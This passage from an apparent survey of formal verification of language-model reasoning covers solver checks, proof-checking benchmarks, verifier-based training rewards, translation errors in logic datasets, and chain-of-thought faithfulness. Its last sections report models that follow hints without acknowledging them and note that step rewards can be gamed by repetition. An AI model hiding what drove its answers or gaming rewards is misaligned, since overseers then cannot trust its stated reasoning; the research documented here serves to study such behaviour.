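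The solver cannot check whether a premise is legitimate. Suppose the model had written "Alice bought her apples on Tuesday", and the premise search had returned the same sentence as support. The sentence contradicts nothing and entails itself, so Z3 would pass the step. Only the judge or a human reader could reject the premise because the story does not mention Tuesday.

### How often chains pass

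Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 that is now well out of date. They used short logic problems from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ and US tax law questions from SARA. The figures for failed chains in this table follow from the paper's other numbers.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
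|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true on ProofWriter, but a pass makes little difference on the biomedical questions. On all three datasets, most chains that failed still had the right answer. The most common fault was an ungrounded step.

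Without the search for missing premises, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of chains passed. Two other checking methods passed at most 14.8% of chains on any dataset. But on ProofWriter and SARA, chains that passed the simpler method had correct answers more often than chains that passed VeriCoT.

A language model rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the text as well supported and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. It rated about a fifth of the common-sense premises as unnecessary.

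The researchers also sent the errors back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the share of correct answers changed by less than 2 points on each dataset, so the feedback mainly made the reasoning easier to verify.

### Steps that name their premises and rule

VeriCoT tests a step against everything established so far. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the model must instead name the premises behind each step. It first reasons in prose, then writes a list of steps, each with an identifier, at most four premises, one conclusion in Lean 4 syntax, and a rule name. Each premise in a problem comes with a formula, so the model translates only its own conclusions.

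In one of the paper's examples, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. When asked whether it is true that she does *not* gain respect, the trained model answers "false" and lists two steps.

| Premises | Conclusion | Rule named by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hattie has moral courage; everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles | Hattie stands up for her principles | universal instantiation and modus ponens |
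| Hattie stands up for her principles; if she does, she gains respect | It is not true that Hattie does not gain respect | modus ponens |

Modus ponens is another name for →-elimination, and universal instantiation is another name for ∀-elimination. The second rule in the table is wrong, or at least incomplete, because modus ponens gives only "Hattie gains respect", and adding the two negations takes a further step. The step still passes an entailment test, because the test uses only the premises and the conclusion, not the name of the rule.

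To see the effect of different tests, suppose a problem states that if Alice has 3 apples, Bob has 5, and that Alice does have 3. A model then writes two steps:

- "Bob has 5 apples. This follows from the two facts by modus tollens." (Modus tollens actually leads from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A".)
- "Bob has 5 apples, and if Alice has 3, Bob has 5. So Alice has 3, by modus ponens." (This reverses the if-then statement.)

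| Test | Bob has 5 | Alice has 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from everything established? | pass | pass |
| Does it follow from the premises the step cites? | pass | fail |
| Does the named rule lead from those premises to it? | fail | fail |

Testing against the cited premises catches the bad argument about Alice, which the broadest test misses because the problem already states the argument's conclusion. Only a rule check catches the wrong rule name in the argument about Bob. Whether this error matters depends on the purpose of the check. It could be a slip or mean that the model misapplies the rule elsewhere.

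Stricter tests also reject more reasoning that is acceptable. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applied the second kind of test to solutions written by people. Z3 found that the cited premises entailed 1,075 of the 1,305 steps it tested, or 82.4%. Some of the other 230 steps may follow from premises that the writer did not cite.

### Proofs in a small formal language

A model can also write the whole proof itself, with a rule for every inference. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models this way. Their natural-deduction language, NDL, is small enough to describe fully in the prompt. Lean is far larger, so a test in Lean would partly measure how much Lean a model had seen in training.

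The simplest proof-writing task has 400 problems in propositional logic, which uses "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" but no quantifiers. For each line of a proof, the checker applies the named rule to the cited formulas and compares the result with what the model wrote.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one problem after describing a correct plan in prose. It had a formula of the form A ∧ B ∧ C, which NDL groups as A ∧ (B ∧ C). The rule that takes the left part of an "and" formula therefore gives A, but Gemini wrote A ∧ B. An entailment test would have passed this line, since A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B ∧ C.

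Arkoudas and Batzoglou also built a tolerant checker that allows such slips if the inference is sound. It repairs missing brackets, ignores double negations and accepts B ∧ A in place of A ∧ B. It still rejects a line that does not follow or that uses a formula the proof has not established.

| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
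| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The tolerant checker raised models' scores by 19 points on average. The gain was largest for models in the middle of the range, which often found a valid argument but wrote it down incorrectly. It was smaller for GPT-4o, which seldom found a valid argument, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which made few errors for the checker to tolerate. The models also often wrote faulty inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

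### Proofs that two programs are equivalent

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five newer models, each on 200 pairs of short programs. In one task, the model decided whether the two programs always give the same result and explained its decision in prose. In another, it had to prove that they do.

The proof consists of claims about matching parts of the programs. Suppose one program adds 1 to x and the other adds 2 to y, and y is twice x beforehand. The claim that y is still twice x afterwards comes down to a formula that a solver can test:

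y = 2x → y + 2 = 2(x + 1)

The checker also tests whether the first claim's result implies what the second one assumes when it joins claims about successive parts. A model may state a claim as an explicit assumption without proving it, and the solver cvc5 then tests that assumption.

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly decided that a program for drawing a fractal and a faster version of it were equivalent, but its prose explanation falsely claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs at the start of every pass through the main loop. In one run, the second pass began with x = 0 in the original and x = 5 in the faster version, which resets x slightly later. The proof required Opus to state exactly what holds at that point, and it eventually gave a correct statement with three separate cases.

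| Model | Right decisions (of 200) | Accepted proofs (of 200) | Share of program statements left to assumptions in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 200 | 188 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 182 | 109 | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 173 | 106 | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 157 | 81 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 194 | 80 | 94.1% |
| All | 906 (of 1,000) | 564 (of 1,000) | |

On 377 of the 1,000 tasks, a model made the right decision but had no accepted proof. It follows that on 35 tasks a model had an accepted proof but made the wrong decision.

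Not all of the 377 cases involve bad reasoning. Of the 436 rejected proofs, 170 were in a form the program could not read. Another 159 contained a faulty step, such as a misapplied rule. A further 61 failed a test of an individual claim or connection, and 46 proved something other than the goal. The 906 right decisions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Every pair in the test was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have been right on all 200 of its pairs.

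An accepted proof may also contain little reasoning by the model. In 38 of GPT-6 Luna's 81 accepted proofs, the model derived nothing and left both programs to the cvc5 solver. The solver tests loops only up to a limited number of rounds, so these checks do not cover every possible run.

A proof can fail even if every assumed claim in it is valid. In 32 first attempts, 23 of them by GPT-6 Luna, the proof failed because a claim did not imply what the next part of the argument required.

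With feedback from the checker, the models filled in some assumptions and revised their proofs at most twice, which raised the number of accepted proofs from 564 to 797. Opus's accepted proofs rose from 109 to 195. The models were less reliable when they checked their own proofs. They agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of individual claims but accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 had refuted.

### Solver checks as training rewards

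Developers can also use these checks to train models. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Whenever the model began a formal inference, a theorem-proving program listed the valid ones, and the model had to choose from that list. The model still translated the problem itself, so it could reason correctly from a mistranslation, but it formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

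The researchers then trained LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta, on its own solutions. When they used only the certified solutions, its accuracy on PrOntoQA rose by up to 17 points. Training on every solution with the right answer did not help, because the questions were true-or-false and many right answers were lucky guesses.

Chen and colleagues used their lists of steps in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned a reward of 1 if every step passed and 0.3 if any step failed, while a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared this reward with one based only on the answer. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning was sound.

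| Training | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% |
| Lists of checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

Step checks greatly improved the reasoning but hardly changed the answers. Training the model to write complete Lean proofs worked poorly. Few passed, and those that did often consisted of one automatic command with little connection to the prose. Larger models can learn from Lean more directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) bases part of the reward on Lean's response to each command in a proof.

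A model rewarded for valid steps can earn the reward by repeating itself. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPRING, a method that rewards a step only if it is valid and new. A new step follows from the problem but not from the model's earlier steps alone, and it does not merely restate a premise.

Suppose Alice has 3 apples, Bob has 2 more than Alice, and Carol has 1 more than Bob. SPRING's definitions would sort these steps as follows.

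| Step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has 5 apples. | valid and new | It follows from the facts about Alice and Bob. |
| Bob has more than 4 apples. | valid, not new | It follows from the previous step. |
| Carol has 6 apples. | valid and new | It also needs the fact that Carol has 1 more than Bob. |
| Carol has at least 0 apples. | tautological | It is true of every count. |
| Alice has 6 apples. | contradictory | The problem gives her 3. |
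| Bob and Carol have 11 apples together. | valid, not new | It follows from the steps about Bob and Carol. |

The last step would score zero for novelty even if it answered the question. The definition suits logic puzzles better than story problems that end with a sum, because most progress in a logic puzzle comes from using another clue.

The full reward, which has a maximum of 1.55, also depends on the answer, the format, the absence of contradictions and whether the steps are consistent with the answer. A right answer with no credit for the steps earns up to 0.85, and a wrong answer with perfect steps earns at most 0.60.

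Ali and colleagues trained four models and tested them on three sets of puzzles. The next table shows the percentage solved on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles ask, for example, who lives in which house. The first two columns show results for the better of two prompt formats.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | SPRING without the novelty reward | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
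| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

SPRING also beat the answer-only rewards by 5 to 11 points on questions from a law-school admission test and by 8 to 16 points on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without the novelty reward, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with an answer-only reward. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's correct solutions were also longer, averaging 35 steps instead of 22.

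The model writes the formal versions of the clues itself. Z3 checks that they lead to exactly one answer, but not that they match the English, so valid deductions from a misread clue can still earn part of the reward.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also trains models to build verifiable proofs for logic problems in English. For example, the training is meant to keep a model from inferring that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager, when the problem does not limit access to managers.

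### Step size, translation and unclear results

The designs differ in the size of a step, in who translates it and in what happens when a check gives no clear result.

| Study | One step is | Who translates | Unclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | a piece of prose of any complexity | a language model, after the reasoning is complete | an untranslatable or ungrounded step makes the chain fail |
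| Chen and colleagues | a conclusion from at most four premises | the dataset translates the problem, and the model its own steps | an unverified step lowers the reward to 0.3 |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | one use of a rule | no one, since the problems are already formulas | syntax beyond repair makes the proof fail |
| Wang and colleagues | a claim about program parts of any size | no one, since the programs are already formal | an "unresolved" step prevents acceptance |
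| Ali and colleagues | one deduction | the model translates both the clues and its steps | unreadable output loses part of the reward |

When a model takes large steps, the solver does more of the reasoning. If the model jumps straight from a long problem to its answer, an entailment test may confirm that the answer follows without showing whether the model could have derived it. Smaller steps show more of the argument but give the model more chances to make notation errors.

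"Unknown" can mean three things. The solver may run out of time on a claim that does follow from the premises. The premises may neither prove nor refute the claim, as with "Alice's apples are green". Or the available formal language may be unable to express the sentence. Only the second is a finding about the step's logic. VeriCoT has no separate label for timeouts, so it presumably labels a step that is too hard for Z3 as ungrounded.

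*SymDiag* (2026) tries to separate translation problems from reasoning errors. It translates each step twice and flags the step if the translations conflict. Invalid syntax in a translation counts as a translation error, while a step fails if it introduces an inconsistency or does not follow.

Counting untested steps can lower the reported pass rate considerably. The human-written solutions in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* contained 1,514 steps. Z3 did not test 209 of them because 143 had no usable translation and another 66 had structural faults, such as a reference to a missing step. Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 1,075 passed, which is 82.4% of the tested steps but 71.0% of all steps.

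## Errors in translating language into logic

A proof based on a mistranslated sentence applies to a different problem from the original. For example, if Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more than Alice, but the translator reverses the comparison, a solver can prove that Bob has 1 apple. It will accept that wrong answer and report that the correct answer, 5, contradicts the problem.

Less drastic translation errors make a formula too strong, meaning it implies more than its sentence does, or too weak, meaning it implies less. The effect depends on whether the formula is a premise or a step that the checker is testing.

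| | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A step that does not follow may pass. | A step that follows may fail. |
| Step | A step that follows may fail. | A step that does not follow may pass. |

If the text is "Bob has at least 5 apples" and the translator writes b = 5, the premise is too strong, and the checker will wrongly accept "Bob has fewer than 7 apples".

### Sentences with more than one reading

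"Alice and Bob have 5 apples" can mean 5 each or 5 in total. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) call a sentence ambiguous if it has several defensible translations that are not equivalent, even when the translator must use a fixed set of predicates and names. They looked for such sentences in two datasets that pair English with formulas. For FOLIO, experts wrote short sets of premises, called stories, and conclusions labeled True, False or Uncertain. GPT-4 generated the about 28,000 sentence-formula pairs in MALLS.

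Of the 275 FOLIO entries they examined, 49 were ambiguous, as were 51 of 100 from MALLS. The same few patterns kept recurring.

| Example | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals. | at least one pet | at least two pets |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds. | "or both" is allowed | "or both" is excluded |
| An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission. | such a mission is enough | such a mission is also required |
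| The cube is red. | there is a red cube | there is only one cube, and it is red |
| A child has a mother. | every child has one | a particular child has one |

(The example about non-profits is a shortened version.) Story problems add the choice between "at least 5" and "exactly 5" for "has 5 apples".

MathGAP generates its English from logical forms, but the English can still be ambiguous. Opedal and colleagues print a problem of depth 3 that asks how many yellow plates Henry has. Most of the problem is straightforward.

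| Facts in the problem | What follows |
|---|---|
| Ella has 11 plates, which is 19 fewer than Jacob has. | Jacob has 30. |
| Evelyn has 16, and Daniel has 10. | Evelyn has 6 more than Daniel. |
| Emma's lead over Jacob equals the difference between Evelyn and Daniel. | Emma has 30 + 6 = 36. |
| Lucy has 2, and Amelia has 6 more than Lucy. | Amelia has 8. |
| Layla has 17, which is 13 fewer than Sophia has. | Sophia has 30. |

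According to the last fact, the number of plates that Emma has more than Henry is the same as the difference between Amelia and Sophia. The formal comp-eq rule uses a signed difference, which is negative if the person named first has less. Let E, H, A and S be the numbers of plates that Emma, Henry, Amelia and Sophia have. The rule gives

E − H = A − S = 8 − 30 = −22

so Henry has 36 + 22 = 58 plates. In ordinary English, however, the difference between 8 and 30 is 22, and "more than Henry" implies that Emma is ahead. On that reading, E − H = 22 and Henry has 14 plates.

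Each answer has a valid proof from its own formula. If the answer key contains only one of them, a model that chose the other reading will lose the point even though it made no mistake in logic or arithmetic. The earlier fact about Evelyn and Daniel doesn't cause this problem because Evelyn has more plates than Daniel.

This ambiguity may have contributed to the models' errors on nonlinear problems, though it probably did not affect every model equally. o1-preview solved most of the depth-7 problems, each of which contained 42 comp-eq sentences, so it seems to have usually interpreted these sentences as intended.

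### How often annotators agree

Two trained annotators independently built MathWorld graphs for the same 125 story problems. Opedal and colleagues found that 107 pairs of graphs (86%) had the same arrangement of containers and types of relation. Only 61 pairs (49%) also matched in every property.

Of the 18 pairs with different structures, 7 differed because the story supported more than one structure. The other 11 involved annotator errors. Among the 46 pairs that differed only in their properties, some differences also came from carelessness and others from valid alternatives. "Carrot sticks", for example, can be the entity "carrot stick", the entity "carrot" with the unit "stick", or the entity "stick" with the attribute "carrot".

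Any of these choices works if the translator uses it consistently. If the translator represents one sentence as describing a container of carrot sticks and the next as describing a container of carrots measured in sticks, the program will treat them as different things and may fail to connect them.

These were short problems with at most a few steps. Opedal and colleagues also considered GSM8K, a collection of longer problems. MathWorld could represent many of them, but the annotators could not reliably produce the representations.

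### Unstated knowledge

Suppose a story says that James eats 22 carrot sticks before dinner and 15 after. Even the structure of this story is ambiguous, because it fits either a part-whole relation or two transfers. The transfer graph takes the number of sticks he started with as the answer. If he has e sticks left at the end, that number is 37 + e, so getting 37 requires the assumption that e is 0, which is not in the story.

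Assuming e = 0 leads to the right answer but can distort a check of the reasoning. Suppose a model writes "James may have started with 40 carrot sticks". This is compatible with the story, since he could have had 3 left, but if the translator has added e = 0, a solver will find that starting with 40 contradicts the premises. Opedal and colleagues mention that the transfers could be kept without the assumption by letting the answer be an expression such as 22 + 15 instead of a single variable in the graph. This would require a more complicated notation for the logical forms.

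FOLIO has the same problem on a small scale. For about 2% of its conclusions, the label is right only if the reader adds background knowledge, and it is unclear whether a translator may add it too. Brunello and colleagues recorded the missing knowledge as a separate formula. This is better than building it into a sentence's translation, because anyone who rejects the assumption can remove it and run the check again.

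### Faulty formulas in the datasets

Even a sentence with only one sensible reading can be translated into the wrong formula. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) reports one example from FOLIO, and another comes from MALLS.

| Sentence | Formula in the dataset | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Some musicians love music. | ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) | This is true whenever anything is not a musician. |
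| A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. | ∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) | The if-then statement is backward. |

Translation errors are common. A 2026 audit by Brunello and colleagues found faulty formulas in 117 of the 275 entries from FOLIO (42.5%) and 42 of the 100 from MALLS. In FOLIO, 29 of the faulty entries had formal defects such as missing parentheses or misspelled symbols. One formula names the same person "bonnie" in some places and "bonne" in another, so a solver will not apply a fact about one to the other. The remaining 88 were well formed but had the wrong meaning, which a program cannot easily detect.

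The 42.5% figure overstates how often a single sentence is wrong. An entry is either one conclusion or a whole story, which averages about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the entry faulty. The 275 entries contain roughly 640 sentences. If each faulty entry has only one bad sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. The share is higher if some entries have more than one.

The errors also affect proof results. When Brunello and colleagues gave the original formulas to Z3, its verdict differed from the dataset's label for 18% of conclusions. Most of these disagreements came from bad formulas, but in 17 cases the label was wrong.

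### How well language models translate

The MathWorld paper of 2023 includes an early test in which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translated story problems into graphs, with 50 worked examples in its prompt. On the easiest of three problem sets, only slightly more than half of its graphs were complete enough to give any answer, and the graphs led to the right answer for about a third of the problems. A system of hand-written rules, based on the earlier program ARIS, solved almost none.

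More recent tests used general logic instead of MathWorld graphs. The researchers split translation into choosing predicates and names, then writing a formula with them. They supplied the predicates and names, along with their meanings, so the models only had to write the formula. Z3 then tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to the dataset's reference formula.

In their 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues used 159 textbook exercises and 1,565 sentences from FOLIO.

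| Model | Textbook exercises | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

Instructors validated the textbook formulas with an automatic tool, but many FOLIO formulas are wrong. The researchers examined 302 FOLIO sentences on which both OpenAI models failed in all five attempts, and the reference formula was wrong for 93 of them.

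The 2026 audit measured the effect of these faults by testing three models on the dataset before and after correcting it. The next table shows the percentage of entries translated correctly.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | FOLIO, corrected and unambiguous | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
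| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

The three models seem about equally good with the original formulas, but Gemma is well ahead with the corrected ones. Part of the improvement may come from better predicates and names, since the researchers also corrected those and gave the models the new versions.

None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and comparable scores for the strongest models do not appear to exist. The scores also do not measure how well a model chooses predicates, which it must do itself when it translates a new text.

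Small error rates compound over a whole text. If a model translates each sentence correctly 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it will translate all six sentences of an average FOLIO story correctly about 69% of the time. At 80% accuracy per sentence, that falls to 26%.

Some published scores measure something else and cannot be compared with these. The original FOLIO test counted a translation as correct if a solver reached the right label from it. A story with one bad sentence could score the same as a story with six, and a bad translation could lead to the right label by luck. The MALLS test used truth tables that ignored quantifiers to compare formulas, so using "there is" where the sentence required "for all" would not lower a formula's score.

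### Errors in human-written proofs

The October 2026 audit *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* also traced failed checks to their causes. It used P-FOLIO, which adds human-written, step-by-step proofs to the problems in FOLIO. The proofs are in English, and each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

More than half of the 868 problems with a human-written proof and a True or False label were unusable. A program could not read the formulas in 105 of them. In another 354, the premises did not entail the labeled answer. This can happen when the conclusion uses a predicate or name that appears in none of the premises. The auditors also set aside 23 problems that needed a parenthesis added or removed, since such a change can alter the meaning, which left 386 problems.

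The model o3-mini then translated the steps. It was instructed to transcribe each step exactly, including any mistakes. If a translator corrects a bad step without flagging the change, the step will pass the check.

In 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%), every step followed from the premises it cited, and the proof reached its goal. Another 173 had at least one step that did not pass. In the remaining 11, every step passed but the proof did not reach its goal.

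Most failures came from incomplete citations rather than errors of logic. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 followed when Z3 could use all the premises of the problem. In one proof, the writer concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had sat in both, but not the premise that he was a German politician.

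The auditors examined the other 39 steps by hand.

| Source of the error | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 21 | A premise denies that a song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is not from the 12th century. |
| Translation | 11 | The premises use "Wildfeed" as a predicate. The translation of "Wildfeed is a program" used it as a name. |
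| Dataset | 7 | The text describes Bob as a businessman, but the formula contains only the broader predicate BusinessPerson. |

Even among these 39 steps, then, 18 failed because of a formula and not because of the writer's reasoning.

Steps that passed can also have bad translations. The auditors compared the translations of 50 randomly chosen passing steps with the English and judged 46 accurate. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Three of the four faulty translations were stronger than the original step, for example because they excluded "or both". If the premises entail the stronger claim, they also entail the weaker original, so these steps were still right to pass. But a later step that relies on the stronger formula might pass when it should fail. The fourth translation confused a predicate with a name, which could produce a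 false pass.

### Back-translation

Translating each formula back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence can reveal errors. A program can do the translation mechanically. The faulty formula about musicians becomes "there is something such that, if it is a musician, it loves music", which is clearly not what the original sentence means. A language model may be a worse choice because it might translate the formula as "some musicians love music" and hide the error.

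In a related test from the 2025 study, a program altered formulas in small ways, such as replacing "and" with "or", and turned the correct formula and up to eight altered ones into English. The models had to pick the version closest to the original sentence. o3-mini chose correctly in 99% of the textbook exercises and 95% of the FOLIO sentences, and GPT-4o-mini in 89% and 91%. The task is harder in practice because there is only one version and the model has to decide whether it is good enough.

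Back-translation can miss an ambiguity if the new sentence is ambiguous in the same way. MathGAP's own template turns the comp-eq form in Henry's problem back into the sentence about Amelia and Sophia. A reader who had the other meaning in mind would think the match was perfect. Comparing one sentence at a time will also miss an unstated assumption that the text needs.

### Several independent translations

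Another remedy is to translate a sentence several times and have a solver test whether the formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one is wrong or the sentence is ambiguous. If the sentence is ambiguous, the checker can keep both readings and test each step against both. In Henry's problem, "Emma has 36 plates" passes on both readings, while "Henry has 58 plates" passes on only one. The solver can compare formulas only if they use the same predicates and names, so those have to be chosen before translating.

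This method misses errors that all the translators share, and different models tend to have trouble with the same sentences. o3-mini failed on about 20% of the FOLIO sentences and GPT-4o-mini on about 27%. Both failed in every attempt on 302 of the 1,565 sentences, compared with about 85 expected if their failures had been independent. Faulty reference formulas account for only 93 of the 302. On some of the others, the models may have made different mistakes, which a comparison would still have exposed. But the failures of these two models, which come from the same company, are clearly not independent. The P-FOLIO audit used a single translator and suggests using several in future work.

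### A restricted vocabulary

In the P-FOLIO audit, o3-mini was instructed to use only predicates and names that already occurred in the problem's formulas. Without this restriction, a translator could invent a new predicate for something the premises already cover, leaving the step unconnected to them.

Nearly all of the 143 steps without a usable translation lacked one because the restricted vocabulary had no predicates that could express them. The restriction also does not prevent the translator from choosing the wrong permitted symbol, and any defects in the vocabulary carry over into the translations. The vocabulary included "Wildfeed", for example, and both BusinessMan and BusinessPerson.

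### Human review

People can catch all of these errors, but they work slowly and sometimes disagree. In the 2026 audit of FOLIO, two reviewers trained in logic each examined half of the entries and then checked the other's half. Before discussion, they disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether the original formula was correct and in 10.2% about whether the sentence was ambiguous.

Brunello and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the work of reviewing formulas. A language model labels each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposes a replacement for any it doesn't label correct. People then review the uncertain formulas, followed by the ones labeled incorrect. In a simulation with Gemma, reviewing 20% of the FOLIO entries was enough to make 90% of the dataset correct. Reviewing the original formulas in random order would have required checking 76% of the entries to reach the same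 level.

The simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. It also put the formulas that the model judged correct at the end of the review. These were about half of the entries, and more than 97% were right, so a reviewer who stops early will miss a few errors. The method also introduced errors into up to 5% of textbook formulas that were already correct.

Reviewers can also have bad instructions. People had already checked the MALLS formulas in which Brunello and colleagues found a 42% error rate. The guidelines for those earlier reviewers gave the sentence "A turtle has a shell and can swim" and accepted this formula for it:

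∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

The formula is true if even one turtle has a shell and can swim. A reviewer who followed the guidelines exactly would have approved it.

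## What a passed or failed check shows about a model

Suppose a proof checker accepts every line of a model's solution to a story problem. That result supports only one of the five premises needed to conclude that the model reasoned correctly and will do so again.

| Premise | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The formulas match the text. | A person or a second translator compares them with the sentences. |
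| The meaning axioms are right. | They give correct results, without contradictions, for many different stories. |
| Every step follows. | The check itself, given the formulas and axioms. |
| The written steps produced the answer. | Experiments change the prompt or the steps, or examine the network's internal activity. |
| The tested problems represent the ones that matter. | The tests use a fair sample of those problems. |

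Mistranslation is a bigger concern than bad axioms. Every story needs new formulas, and translators often get them wrong. The axioms are few and shared by all the stories, so each one only has to be fixed once. Finding the faulty axioms still takes varied tests. For example, the part-whole axiom fails when two parts have the same size, so a test set in which the parts always differ in size would never reveal the problem.

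### Two routes from question to answer

A model that has memorized the answer 5 from its training data can still write "Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more, so Bob has 3 + 2 = 5." It might have written the same text if it had done the addition. A proof checker checks only the text, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference as two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written steps and one that bypasses them. The paper sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

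- **Sufficiency:** the steps make the answer more predictable.
- **Completeness:** they capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing them changes the answer.

A remembered answer with a perfect proof attached could meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the test of necessity.

### Unmentioned hints

Many experiments on faithfulness use hints. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that favors a wrong answer, and looks at the cases where the model switches to that answer. If the chain of thought does not mention the hint, it leaves out something that changed the answer.

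Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases a written hint changed the answer. The table shows how often the models acknowledged the hint in those cases.

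| Content of the hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer. | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer. | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key. | 79.4% |
| All | 69.7% |

The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. These rates depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study but 39% in the Anthropic study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for acknowledgment was broader. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

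Which text the checker receives also matters. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning and never in its final responses.

A logic check should catch many of these cases, because a valid proof from true premises cannot end in a wrong answer. The use of a helpful hint is harder to detect, since a model can copy the right answer and attach a valid proof. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

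*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still be accurate about the others. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts such a chain as unfaithful, but notes that steps can influence an answer even if they omit crucial parts of the decision. An unmentioned hint is therefore evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but not evidence that the written steps had no effect.

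### Falsifying, deleting and resampling steps

A more direct test is to change the steps and see what happens to the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu introduced an error into one step of each correct solution, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the new answer was wrong.

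| Model | GSM8K story problems | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 12% | about 78% |

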